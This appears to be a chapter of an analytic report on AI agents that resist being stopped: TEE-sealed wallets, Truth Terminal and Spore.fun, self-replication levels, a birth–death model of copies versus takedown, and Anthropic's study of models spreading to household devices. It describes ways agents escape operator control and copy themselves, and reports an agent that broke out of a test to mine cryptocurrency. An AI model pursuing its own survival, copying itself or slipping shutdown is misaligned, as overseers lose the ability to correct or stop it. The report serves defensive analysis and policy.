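The three systems differ in who could correct them, though people often describe them all as having no controller. Ooki DAO's voters could change its software. The DAO's investors couldn't recover their money themselves, but Ethereum's users could recover it for them by acting together. Tornado Cash is more like The DAO than it looks. Brownworth and colleagues write that nobody could alter it "unless changes were made to Ethereum itself", and Ethereum's users made such a change in 2016 to recover The DAO's money. A large enough coalition of users could still empty or disable Tornado Cash's pools, but there is little sign that one wants to.

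In 2016 the coalition had an unusually easy task. The fund held 14% of all ether, so many of the people who had to agree had lost money themselves. The thief had to wait 40 days, during which the ether sat in known accounts. Ethereum was only a year old, so few other businesses depended on it, and its users mostly trusted one group of developers. By contrast, the victims of money laundering through Tornado Cash are mostly outsiders with no say in Ethereum's rules, while many insiders value the privacy Tornado Cash gives them.

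Later attempts to reverse losses suggest how much those conditions had helped the DAO fork. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a contract on which many digital wallets relied, freezing more than 500,000 ether. Nobody had stolen the money, and its owners were known. But when developers proposed another fork to release it, 55% of the vote in a 2018 poll, weighted by ether, was against the proposal. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit, and some prominent investors called for a reversal. Developers replied that the thieves had started moving the ether at once, and that reversing those transfers would disrupt many unrelated transactions.

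A split would also be far more disruptive today. Ethereum now carries large amounts of stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to exchange for dollars. If the chain split, each stablecoin would exist on both chains, but its issuer would have enough dollars to redeem only one copy. Users would probably have to follow whichever chain the main issuers chose, so a few companies could have more influence over the next fork than thousands of node operators.

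Most of those companies can already act alone to freeze their own stablecoins at a particular address. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, expect control of ownerless software to move to companies like these at the edge of the network, along with websites that can stop listing a program and data services that can refuse to supply it. This works best against software that needs dollars or outside information, and badly against a pool of ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

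A coalition of block builders could keep Tornado Cash transactions off Ethereum only if nearly every builder joined. Brownworth and colleagues found that 12 builders produced about 79% of Ethereum's blocks, a small enough group to coordinate. But Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if the builders of 90% of blocks refused all Tornado Cash transactions, the average user would wait only about two minutes for another builder to accept. To shut the pools completely, most of the participants who check blocks would also have to reject any block that contained such a transaction. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign of anyone trying this.

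## Agents sealed in hardware that pay their own way: Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Tornado Cash can do only the few things its makers wrote into it. Since 2024, programmers have used similar blockchains to support AI agents, whose behaviour nobody can list in advance. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines self-sovereign agents as AI systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Truth Terminal and Spore.fun were early steps toward such systems. Both attracted a lot of money, and people kept more control over both than the publicity suggested.

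### Locking out the operator

An AI model is too large to run on a blockchain, so an agent needs an ordinary computer. Whoever administers that computer can normally read the agent's passwords, edit its instructions or delete it. To give up these powers, an operator needs sealed hardware for the agent to run on, money that only the agent can spend, and a market where the agent can buy computing power without an account in anyone's name.

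The sealed place is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't inspect or alter. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and keeps other software out. An agent running there can create its own passwords and keys without any person seeing them.

The operator could be lying about this, so the TEE also has to prove which code it is running. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip maker. Anyone can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published code. If they match, and the code contains no way to copy the keys out or take orders from the operator, the operator can't override the agent. But a TEE protects a program with an off switch just as well, so the proof is useful only to someone who has read the code.

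*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent called tee_hee_he, whose software created the credentials for its X account and Ethereum wallet inside a TEE, so none of its developers could post or pay in its name during the run. The design included a timed release so that people could recover the credentials later.

A cryptocurrency wallet is essentially a private key, and whoever has the key can spend the money. If the key exists only inside the TEE, the operator can't cut the agent's budget. There is also no bank to freeze the agent's account or reverse a mistake. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino, 2025) mentions an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde that mistakenly sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

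The agent can then spend its money on computing. On networks such as Akash and io.net, anyone can rent out spare processors or pay to use them in cryptocurrency, and software matches the two sides. Phala, a similar network, offers machines with TEEs. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) notes that an agent can also buy a model's answers without an account, because Venice.ai sells the output of open-weight models for cryptocurrency.

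| What the agent relies on | Who loses a lever | Who still has one |
|---|---|---|
| A TEE | The operator and the machine's administrator, who can't read the keys or change the code | The machine's host, who can turn it off; the chip maker, whose keys support the proof |
| Its own wallet | The operator, who can't stop the money; banks | Exchanges, which can refuse its tokens; stablecoin issuers, which can freeze theirs |
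| A computing market | Cloud companies, which have no account to close | Each host, who can stop renting to it |
| An open-weight model | The model's developer, who can't withdraw it | Whoever runs the model for the agent |
| A social media account with its password in the TEE | The operator, who can't post in the agent's name | The site, which can limit or suspend the account |

Many agents lack some of these parts. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that supposedly funded its own existence, improved itself and replicated without human help. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, objected that such projects depend on models run by highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* An agent can avoid that dependence by using an open-weight model, but that model would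 be weaker.

TEEs are also less secure than this description suggests. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could forge the proofs by extracting the keys that sign them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post whose author works at a company that builds on TEEs, reports that Intel and AMD don't count such attacks among those their chips protect against, and that software updates can't fix the weakness. In one demonstration, the researchers used a forged proof to join a blockchain's test network and obtain a secret meant only for genuine TEEs.

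An agent that moved its keys to a new host because of a forged proof could lose its money in the same way. Police could conceivably use this to seize a harmful agent's funds, but thieves could use it too. The post also suggests that chip makers may keep the master keys for their processors. If so, a government that could compel both the chip maker and the machine's host could probably open a TEE without any special equipment.

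### Truth Terminal and its human operator

Truth Terminal began as an art project. In 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey trained an open-weight Llama model on a small collection of texts, including conversations with a version of Claude, and gave it an account on X. The model posted crude jokes, messages promoting a mock religion based on an obscene internet image, and requests for money, including money for its own servers.

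Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, offered Truth Terminal $50,000 in Bitcoin. When he asked where to send the money, the agent made up an address, according to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*. Anything sent there would have been lost for good. Ayrey created a real wallet, connected the agent to it and corrected the post. The agent's first purchase was access to an image generator, for which it paid Ayrey $1,000.

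In October, cryptocurrency traders created a token called GOAT in response to the agent's posts and promoted it. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) puts the peak value of all GOAT at $1 billion that December. The agent's own share was soon worth more than $1 million, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* (Agnew), and MDZ later put the agent's earnings at $66 million.

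Such figures overstate what the agent could have spent, because selling a large holding of a joke token pushes its price down. Ayrey later sold most of the Fartcoin (another joke token) that people had donated to the agent, privately, to avoid crashing the market. Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* reports that he sold on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". Vasileva's *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* reports that the agent's wallets kept more than $7.4 million worth of Fartcoin.

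Ayrey controlled the agent's money. In a statement reported in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he said he managed the agent's wallet and planned to transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. He said he would leave the tokens alone until there was a transparent process for deciding what to do with them.

Ayrey also had some control over what the agent posted. He said that it wrote all its posts itself, but he told Agnew that he selected among branches of its output and steered it towards the more novel ones. Both statements can be true, since he could select and steer the output without writing it. This role also put him in a good position to notice a harmful post and hold it back.

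Ayrey therefore had most of what he needed to correct Truth Terminal, but he couldn't stop the trade in GOAT, because other people had created the token and owned most of it. He also had a conflict of interest, because people had given him 1.25 million GOAT and anything he did to the agent might affect the token's price. He said he hadn't traded since the token took off, because he knew too much about how the agent worked to trade fairly. Traders had to take his word that his holdings wouldn't influence how he ran the agent.

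### Spore.fun's design

Spore.fun was a more serious attempt to run agents without human involvement. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala launched it on 25 December 2024 and described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Phala's network. It had its own wallet and an X account, and it created the account's credentials inside the TEE.

Each new agent issued a token on the Solana blockchain, promoted it on X, and used the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. The software then created a wallet and a token for each child and copied the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often it posted or how it phrased its prompts. If an agent missed the target within a set time, such as 14 days, it shut itself down and its remaining money went into a common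 fund.

People still had a say in the design. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) explains that the owners of a parent's tokens could vote on proposals for its children's characteristics and purpose.

Hu and Rong studied the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent (all but 946 were replies to other accounts), traced payments on the blockchain and interviewed two of the developers. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations: two in the first, called Adam and Eve, then six, four and one. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running. It had about $114,000 in its wallet, and its token was worth $1.1 million in total.

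### What ended the other agents

Hu and Rong don't give a separate cause for each agent's end, but they describe strong outside pressure. The most damaging came from "snipers", traders and automated programs that look for new tokens. Payments on Solana are public, so snipers could watch the parent's wallet and buy up a child's first tokens the moment they launched. This left little for ordinary buyers and drained the money the child needed to get started, and it wiped out a whole generation of agents.

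The developers responded with a patch that split the parent's money across seven trial launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. Ordinary buyers complained that this amounted to a scam announced in advance. The next version launched tokens in random stages, abandoned any that attracted suspicious buying, and published a token's address only once the demand looked genuine. Hu and Rong consider these repairs crucial to the later generations' survival, although Phala advertises agents that "evolve without human intervention".

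Demand for joke tokens was just as important. Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted a lot of money almost as soon as they launched, before either agent had done much to earn it. When the market cooled, an agent could miss its target even if it was working well.

The shutdown rule was a bad way to correct agents because it removed those whose tokens sold poorly, whether or not they had done anything wrong. An agent that deceived its buyers and sold enough tokens would have kept running and passed on its settings.

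Strangers could also change how an agent behaved. The agents stored every reply they received and drew on those replies when writing later posts, so trolls could make an agent repeat an insult by sending the insult many times. Adam and Eve started with identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations they reacted differently to a plan to let people help design their children. Adam posted that it wanted no "human-interaction features" in its line, while Eve welcomed them. Hu and Rong attribute this to the agents' different stored memories, not to real intentions. Tong then wrote separate rules for the two lines. Adam's would have no protection against snipers, while Eve's would accept people's proposals and set aside money for running costs.

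### Could the developers switch the agents off?

Hu and Rong give conflicting accounts of whether Spore.fun's developers could shut down its agents. *Spore in the Wild* says the developers had a "kill switch" and could end any agent at will. *Sovereign Agents*, published the following year, says they could not do this or access an agent's keys.

The earlier account seems more reliable because it comes from a detailed study of the experiment that included interviews with the developers. The later one may describe the designers' goal or a newer version. Developers can also stop an agent without being able to read its keys. If the kill switch worked during the study, Spore.fun had neither an accountability gap nor an incapacitation gap, because its developers were known and could stop any agent.

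Repair would still have been difficult. If the only copy of a wallet's key is inside a TEE, shutting down the agent may make its money inaccessible. The developers could then stop an agent that had cheated its buyers but couldn't repay them from its funds, unless the agent's code first sent the money elsewhere, as the shutdown rule did.

X also had some control over the agents. It limited accounts to 2,400 posts a day, banned inauthentic accounts and required users of its developer tools to have a verified phone number on record. A suspended agent would have lost its main way of attracting buyers, and with it the income that paid for its computing.

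### Infrastructural hardness

Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly an agent's underlying systems resist being stopped or changed by any one party. They divide those systems into six layers: the cables and data centres, the internet's basic protocols, the blockchain, the computing market, the TEE, and the agent itself. A layer is harder if many independent machines run it, if only the agent has the keys to its resources, if changes need wide agreement, if the agent has enough money to keep going, and if nobody can edit the code. Past choices can also harden a layer by making later changes more difficult.

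On this view, an agent's independence depends on where it runs, not on how capable it is. A highly capable agent on a rented cloud server is soft because the cloud company can delete it, while a very simple program on a blockchain can be hard. An agent can also be hard in only one respect. Freysa, another experiment, guarded prize money while people tried to talk it into paying out. Nobody could override its decisions about the money except by persuading it, but it had no such independence in anything else.

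Hu and Rong rate Spore.fun as close to the hardest possible arrangement and Truth Terminal as softer, partly because X could suspend Truth Terminal's account. But Spore.fun's agents needed X just as much. The six layers don't include social media sites, so an agent can score well on all six and still depend on a company that could quickly cut off its income.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

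*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies fit together, rejects the common claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive". It distinguishes two meanings of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if it can resist tampering, censorship and shutdown.

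A wallet provides neither. It lets an agent make payments without asking a person each time, which Allen and colleagues call automation. Ordinary payment systems can do this too. Whoever runs the servers can still turn them off.

Truth Terminal didn't have exclusive control of its wallet, and Ayrey could have stopped the agent at any time. He managed the money, which people had given to his art project, although news reports described the agent as the first AI millionaire.

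Spore.fun is a harder case, because its agents had TEEs as well as wallets. A TEE protects an agent's secrets, but whoever runs the machine can still turn it off. Spore.fun's creators came from Phala, the network that hosted it, so the same people had influence over both the software and the machines. An agent with enough money could in principle have rented a computer elsewhere, if it had already put a copy of itself beyond Phala's reach. Hu and Rong don't report that any of them did.

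The objection therefore holds for both cases, though it doesn't rule out someone building an agent that resists shutdown. Allen and colleagues themselves list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency, and call for research into which threats are realistic.

They may also underestimate how much a wallet matters when nobody intervenes. An ordinary agent stops when its operator loses interest and stops paying the bill, but an agent with its own money can keep running unless someone acts to stop it. Spore.fun's original agent had $114,000 to spend on computing, so if everyone had forgotten about it in May 2025, it could have kept running for some time.

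### When the operator dies

That could become a serious problem if an agent's operator dies or loses the keys that control it. Nobody has documented an agent that outlived its operator in this way. Hu and Fangting imagine such agents in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design that explores a possible future by inventing documents from it.

In Hu and Fangting's scenario, an agent goes on trading after its owner's death because nothing on the blockchain distinguishes a dead owner from one who is asleep. The same happens if the owner is a DAO whose members gradually leave. Nobody is checking the agent any more, and its behaviour gradually changes as it switches models and accumulates memories. It stops if it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its wallet, provided somebody has kept its data and a machine that can run it. Hu and Fangting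 call such agents "feral", like farm animals that have escaped and bred in the wild.

Their remedy is a fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035, which they published on a website that imitates the real list of standards. It requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, a group of verified people votes on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent becomes common property. The registry is also fictional, but the idea builds on two real Ethereum proposals, one that gives agents a lasting identity and another that lets people leave their tokens to someone in a will.

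Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own standard. A thief could bribe witnesses to register a living owner as dead, or someone with a dead owner's keys could hide the death. An automatic transfer could also reward murder, as life insurance sometimes does. Requiring more witnesses and giving owners time to prove they are alive would help, but it would bring back the notaries and courts that blockchains were meant to avoid. In their last scenario, an agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, names an invented human as its heir and in effect inherits itself. Nobody could force an operator to adopt the standard, either.

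They dismiss termination, the simplest alternative, arguing that such an agent has no off switch to pass on. But an operator could build one in before launch. The agent's code could require a signature from its owner every 90 days. If none arrived, the agent would finish or cancel its outstanding business, send its money to a named person and stop. This would need no registry of deaths and would work equally well if the owner lost their keys. Outsiders could use the TEE to verify that the rule was in the code. Developers already build timers into agents, such as Spore.fun's deadline and tee_hee_he's timed release. The main drawback is that a useful agent might shut down because its owner was in hospital.

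An operator who wanted an agent to last forever would leave the timer out, and some people seem to want such an agent. Hu and Long built a website where visitors draft instructions for an agent that would act for them after they die and that no relative or court could overrule. One visitor asked for an agent to keep retouching their social media photos, explaining, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." The website only simulates these agents and has never activated one.

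## Agents that copy themselves: the race between spread and takedown

An agent whose operator leaves out the timer may still run on a single machine, and whoever owns that machine can turn it off. If the agent has copied itself to forty machines in ten countries, turning one off leaves thirty-nine, and any of those can start a replacement. People can then stop the agent only if they remove copies faster than it makes new ones.

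OpenAI's agents didn't get this far in July. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out that they earned nothing, held no money and bought no computing. Their weights also stayed on OpenAI's computers. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that somebody could have unplugged those computers if all else had failed.

### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, by Wenjie Qu, Xuandong Zhao, Jiaheng Zhang and Dawn Song, describes four levels on the way to an agent that nobody can easily stop.

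| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that its operator provides | The operator ends the program or revokes its passwords |
| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its own costs | The host shuts down its machine or closes its account, however much money it has |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on new machines and pass on its keys, rules and memory | People remove copies faster than the agent makes them |
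| 4 | Rewrite its own code and strategies, test the changes and undo bad ones | The same, but the agent may find a way around whatever worked before |

Spore.fun's original agent was roughly at level 2, since it paid its own bills but depended on Phala's machines.

An agent reaches level 2 when the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a week, at least covers its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op

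The cost includes running the model, renting servers, paying for tools and transactions, and the work wasted on failed attempts. At level 3, the agent's survival depends on a different condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which working copies start, and λ_takedown is the rate at which people remove them.

An agent doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. If it runs on machines it has broken into, it doesn't pay for computing, so it could copy itself without first earning money.

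Qu and colleagues also consider who gets the money. If all the copies share a wallet with their developer, the developer can slow or stop them by withdrawing the funds, which isn't possible if each copy has its own wallet. In a third arrangement, each copy keeps what it needs and pays the developer part of any surplus, like a tax. Qu and colleagues expect the first arrangements to be ones that pay developers, because developers profit from them. Those payments might lead investigators to a person whom a court can fine, even if that person can no longer stop the copies.

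### Can an agent earn its keep?

There is little evidence that agents can support themselves, and much of it is old. The agent Manus succeeded 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of freelance projects such as animation and architectural design. Agents have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to what they can earn now. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark that measured both what agents earn and what they cost.

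One user reported that an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The developer MiniMax puts the cost of running its M2.5 model at about a dollar an hour, or about $168 a week. At that price, the blogging agent would have had about $32 left for tools, hosting and mistakes. One good week is also weak evidence of future earnings, since the site that paid for the posts could change its rules.

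Better agents won't necessarily be richer, because their competitors will be better too. Ball expects agents to bid down the price of online piecework until it barely pays for their computing. He guesses that many would turn to crime, which sometimes pays better. Qu and colleagues worry that agents that optimise for revenue might do the same, even if their developers meant them to do honest work. But they also point out that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at everything, or all the time, so one narrow line of business could be enough.

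The boldest claim to have solved this problem came from the developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, according to Digi24. Conway was Sigil Wen's supposedly self-funding AI. If Buterin was right that it relied on other companies' models, those companies could have cut it off however much money it had.

To support the claim, the developers would have to publish accounts that separate customer revenue from money people gave the agents out of curiosity. Truth Terminal grew rich on gifts and joke tokens, but a thousand agents like it would have had to compete for money from the same investors looking for amusement.

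ITWeb argues that the parts of a self-sovereign agent are already for sale, so building one doesn't require solving any research problem. That is mostly true of wallets, payment systems and rented computing, but an operator can't buy steady customers for an agent.

Stolen computing makes this less of an obstacle. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, who reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining on ordinary computers earns very little, but even a small income is profit if someone else pays for the electricity.

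### Why twenty copies are harder to remove than one

The copying condition compares averages, but chance matters when there are only a few copies. A birth–death model, which biologists use to study small populations, can show how much. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates for any real agent.

Suppose each copy starts 0.12 new copies a day on average, and people remove each copy at a rate of 0.10 a day. The agent satisfies the copying condition, though only just. Now take a single copy and ask what happens to it first. With probability 0.10/0.22, or about 0.45, people remove it before it makes a copy, and the agent is gone. With probability 0.55 it makes a copy first, and then both copies' lines have to die out. If q is the probability that one copy's line eventually dies out, then

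q = 0.45 + 0.55q²

The solution that applies is q = 0.10/0.12, or about 0.83. So a lone copy's line will usually die out, even though it copies itself faster than people remove it. If n copies have independent fates, the probability that all their lines die out is about 0.83^n.

| Copies at the start | Probability that all their lines die out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.03 |
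| 50 | 0.0001 |

Defenders have a strong reason to act early. If an agent has twenty copies and defenders delete nineteen in one raid, they raise the chance that it disappears from 3% to 83%, even if they then go back to removing copies as slowly as before. If the agent had 2,000 copies, the same raid would leave 1,981 and barely change its chance of disappearing.

Defenders are also likely to respond late. In this model, about 81% of agents that start as one copy are gone within 100 days, perhaps before anyone hears of them. Those that survive have an average of about 39 copies by then, and an agent with that many copies almost never dies out by chance.

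The other way for defenders to win is to remove copies faster. If they raise the removal rate to 0.15 a day, above the copying rate, the agent will die out however many copies there are, but a larger population will take longer to disappear. On average, twenty copies would shrink to one in about 100 days, while 2,000 would take more than 250. Each copy could do harm until it is removed.

The weakest assumption in the model is that each copy survives or fails independently of the others. Suppose all twenty copies rent their servers through one account, so that all of them stop if the hosting company closes it. If there is an even chance that the company does so in the first month, the agent has at least a 50% chance of dying out, not 3%. Sharing a wallet that a stablecoin issuer can freeze, or relying on a single model provider, would have the same effect. Investigators may therefore achieve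 more by looking for something all the copies need than by chasing them one at a time.

Ordinary worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, also have a shared weakness. Every infected machine follows the same plan, so one software patch can stop them all (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026). An agent that works out a new plan for each machine is less likely to fail everywhere at once. An agent at level 4 might also notice that its copies share an account and open several more.

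The model also overestimates how far the agent would spread, because it puts no limit on the number of copies. A real agent would run out of customers, cheap servers or poorly protected machines, and its copying would slow down.

### What Anthropic found on cheap devices

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks an agent would need to master to copy itself without permission. The tasks covered getting money and computing power, stealing the model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The models completed many of the tasks but didn't yet pose a credible threat.

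Models have improved quickly since then. Live Science reports that on one complete test of hacking and self-replication, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% within 12 months, and OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%. But neither company publishes the weights of its best models, so one of these models would first have to steal its own weights from its developer, which an open-weight model wouldn't need to do.

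On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether small open-weight models could spread outside data centres, on badly protected household devices. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman bought fifteen Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter Google model across them, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or roughly 17 words a minute.

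The researchers then tested copying on a network of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the July attack, spread to all eight in four of five trials and to seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the study managed this.

The result has two large limitations. The simulated devices let in anyone who tried to connect, and Anthropic describes the success rate as an upper limit on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also installing a smaller model rather than a copy of itself, according to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, and the smaller model had not been shown to be able to spread further. Models capable enough to spread are still too big for such devices.

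Anthropic expects that to change soon. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will be able to replicate by the end of 2026, less than four weeks from now, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. The projection could easily be off by some months in either direction. It also concerns only what models could do, and someone would still have to release one that can replicate.

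Small models got better at one part of copying themselves by learning from their failures. At first, a model with 9 billion parameters set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware 45% of the time. When it had notes from earlier attempts, its success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. The model's weights did not change, so this is a modest version of the adaptation that Qu and colleagues place at level 4.

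In the same article, setting up the software took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours. Anthropic also considered Kimwolf, a real network of about two million hijacked devices, most of them TV boxes. A network of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the larger model, but together they would have no more computing power than about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Such an agent would be very hard to eliminate but not very powerful, at least until smaller models get better.

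The agent might also be fragile. The 133,000 figure assumes fifteen boxes for each copy, and in Anthropic's demonstration each box held a different part of the model. Unless a copy keeps spares, it stops working when it loses any one box. If people clean up or unplug each box at a rate of 0.10 a day, a copy will lose one about every 16 hours. Replacing a box may be quicker than setting up the whole model, but the agent would probably spend much of its time on repairs.

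Internet providers can speed up removal. After an earlier botnet, Mirai, infected household devices, some providers quarantined infected customers, cutting them off from most of the internet until they dealt with the problem. This cleaned up 92% of infections within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who received no notice, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If removal happens at a steady rate, those figures correspond to about 0.18 and 0.10 a day. In the birth–death example, where each copy produces new ones at a rate of 0.12 a day, quarantine alone would make the number of copies shrink instead of grow.

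A real AI agent might be harder to remove than Mirai, which disappears when the owner restarts the device. It could also copy itself faster than in the example. A small model that needs 28 to 51 hours to set up each copy could start at most 0.5 to 0.9 copies a day, and fewer after counting failures and the time needed to find and enter a new device. Nobody has measured how quickly a real agent copies itself or how quickly its copies are removed, so it is too early to say whether it would spread faster than it could be taken down.

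Anthropic recommends making devices harder to enter, but also preparing for such agents being "here to stay" (study quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*). Anthropic sells access to its models without releasing their weights, so it could gain from restrictions on open-weight competitors. That is a reason for other researchers to repeat the experiments, though Anthropic itself reported most of the limitations above.

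### What the Conficker takedown left behind

Defenders have dealt with a widespread self-copying program before. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw it exploited, but many people hadn't installed the update.

Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated a new list of web addresses and checked them for instructions from the worm's makers. In February 2009 Microsoft announced a coalition to block those addresses, and the coalition became known as the Conficker Working Group. Its members included ICANN, which coordinates internet names; the domain registry operators VeriSign, Neustar and Afilias; China's national registry; the security companies Symantec and F-Secure; the Shadowserver Foundation; and researchers from Georgia Tech. The group calculated upcoming addresses and registered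 or blocked them before the makers could use them. When a new version of the worm raised the number of addresses from 250 a day to 50,000, the group persuaded registries in about a hundred countries to help.

This mostly worked, though in April 2009 the makers still reached some computers through direct connections between infected machines, and used them to send spam and sell fake security software. They never carried out the enormous attack many people had feared.

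Cleaning the infected computers went much worse, and the group's own review counted this as its biggest failure. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. Countries with national centres to help people clean their computers had done no better than others.

Those million infected machines were tolerable because Conficker did little without instructions. An AI agent with its own model can decide what to do next, so isolating it from its makers wouldn't make it harmless. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI-powered malware to work with little or no outside direction. Cleaning the infected machines, which the Conficker response left unfinished, therefore matters most against such agents.

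Blocking is more promising against an agent that rents its computers, because the agent has to pay for them. Hosting and payment companies could then do what domain registries did against the Conficker worm in 2009. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a permanent exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool signs of hostile agents and coordinate action against them. An agent can divide its work among several companies so that none of them sees enough to recognise it, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with model providers. The Conficker group took about three months to form after the worm appeared. In the birth–death example, an agent that survived that long would typically have dozens of copies.

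### Prevent them or live with them?

In November 2026 Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organisation, published a report on "sovereign agents", AI agents that pursue their own survival. Digi24 reports that Hayum thinks one could arise if someone tells an agent to survive, if someone gives it a task too long or difficult to finish, or if the agent concludes that staying in operation is the best way to do its job.

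Hayum makes eight recommendations, most of which aim at prevention. Developers and government agencies should test for such behaviour in secure environments and set up a joint group to work on the problem. New laws should strengthen security at the points an agent has to pass through, including identity checks and payment systems. The United States should lead an international effort to limit the release of open-weight models, and people who launch sovereign agents should be liable for the harm those agents do. Hayum also wants the country to limit how much such agents could do, in case prevention fails.

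Controls on hosting and payments would affect both conditions that Qu and colleagues describe. If a hosting company must know who its customers are, an agent with no person behind it has to find another host or pay someone to pose as the customer. Either raises its costs and slows its copying. If the company finds one harmful copy, it can look for others on servers rented by the same customer and shut them down together. A payment company can freeze the money meant for the next server.

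These controls do nothing about hijacked TV boxes, which have no customer to check. They are also weak in markets where anyone can rent a stranger's processor with cryptocurrency. Hayum's liability rule has a similar limit, because a court has to find the person who launched the agent.

Qu and colleagues also favour controls on the environment. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents computing, adding costs or delays to fully automated transactions, and using tests to tell people from machines. The tests seem the weakest of these measures, because an agent could use RentaHuman, a website Qu and colleagues describe, to hire someone to pass them. They accept that such measures would make self-sovereign agents rarer without ruling them out, and warn that even a few could do a lot of damage, as early computer viruses did.

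Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are certain to come. He has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release swarms of them as performance art or because they believe mere computation can't be dangerous. He wants to fight the harmful agents but let the lawful ones work. Every agent would have a permanent identifier that linked it to a person or showed that no person was behind it. Agents that committed crimes would lose access to legitimate businesses, and the authorities would freeze their assets. Agents with no human behind them would also face limits on buying houses or operating heavy machinery.

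One version of Ball's scheme would tie the identifier to the model. If enough agents based on a model committed crimes, every self-sovereign agent based on it would lose access. Ball thinks this would give the AI systems that increasingly build new models a reason to make those models behave well. Developers would have the same reason, but the rule would also punish well-behaved agents and their customers for other agents' crimes.

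All three want computing companies to know more about who is renting their machines, and none expects prevention to work completely. They disagree about whether a lawful agent with no owner should be allowed to support itself financially. Ball argues that a complete ban would push agents into crime, as prohibition did with the drug trade. Hayum considers an agent that nobody can stop dangerous even if it behaves well now, because that could change.

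If lawful agents can earn money, some of them will spend it on more copies, so Ball's policy would probably produce more agents than a ban would. Under a ban, however, a larger share of agents would make their money through crime. Which policy does less harm depends on how strongly agents respond to the chance to earn money legally, and there is no good evidence about that yet.

Ball's comparison with drugs also has a weakness, because a ban would act on the people who release such agents as well as on the agents. Some of those people have companies and bank accounts to lose. The rich people Ball met would have good reason to take Hayum's liability rule seriously, though, as Qu and colleagues point out, an anonymous programmer with a stolen server would not.

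Hayum and Ball also disagree about open-weight models. Hayum wants governments to limit their release, while Ball thinks people may need more of them for self-defence. Anthropic's study gives Hayum some support, since GLM-5.2 did the copying and nobody can now recall it. Limits would therefore come too late for GLM-5.2, but they could delay the small, capable models that would fit on a TV box. The delay would help most if manufacturers used it to stop selling boxes that strangers can access.

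### Measures of last resort

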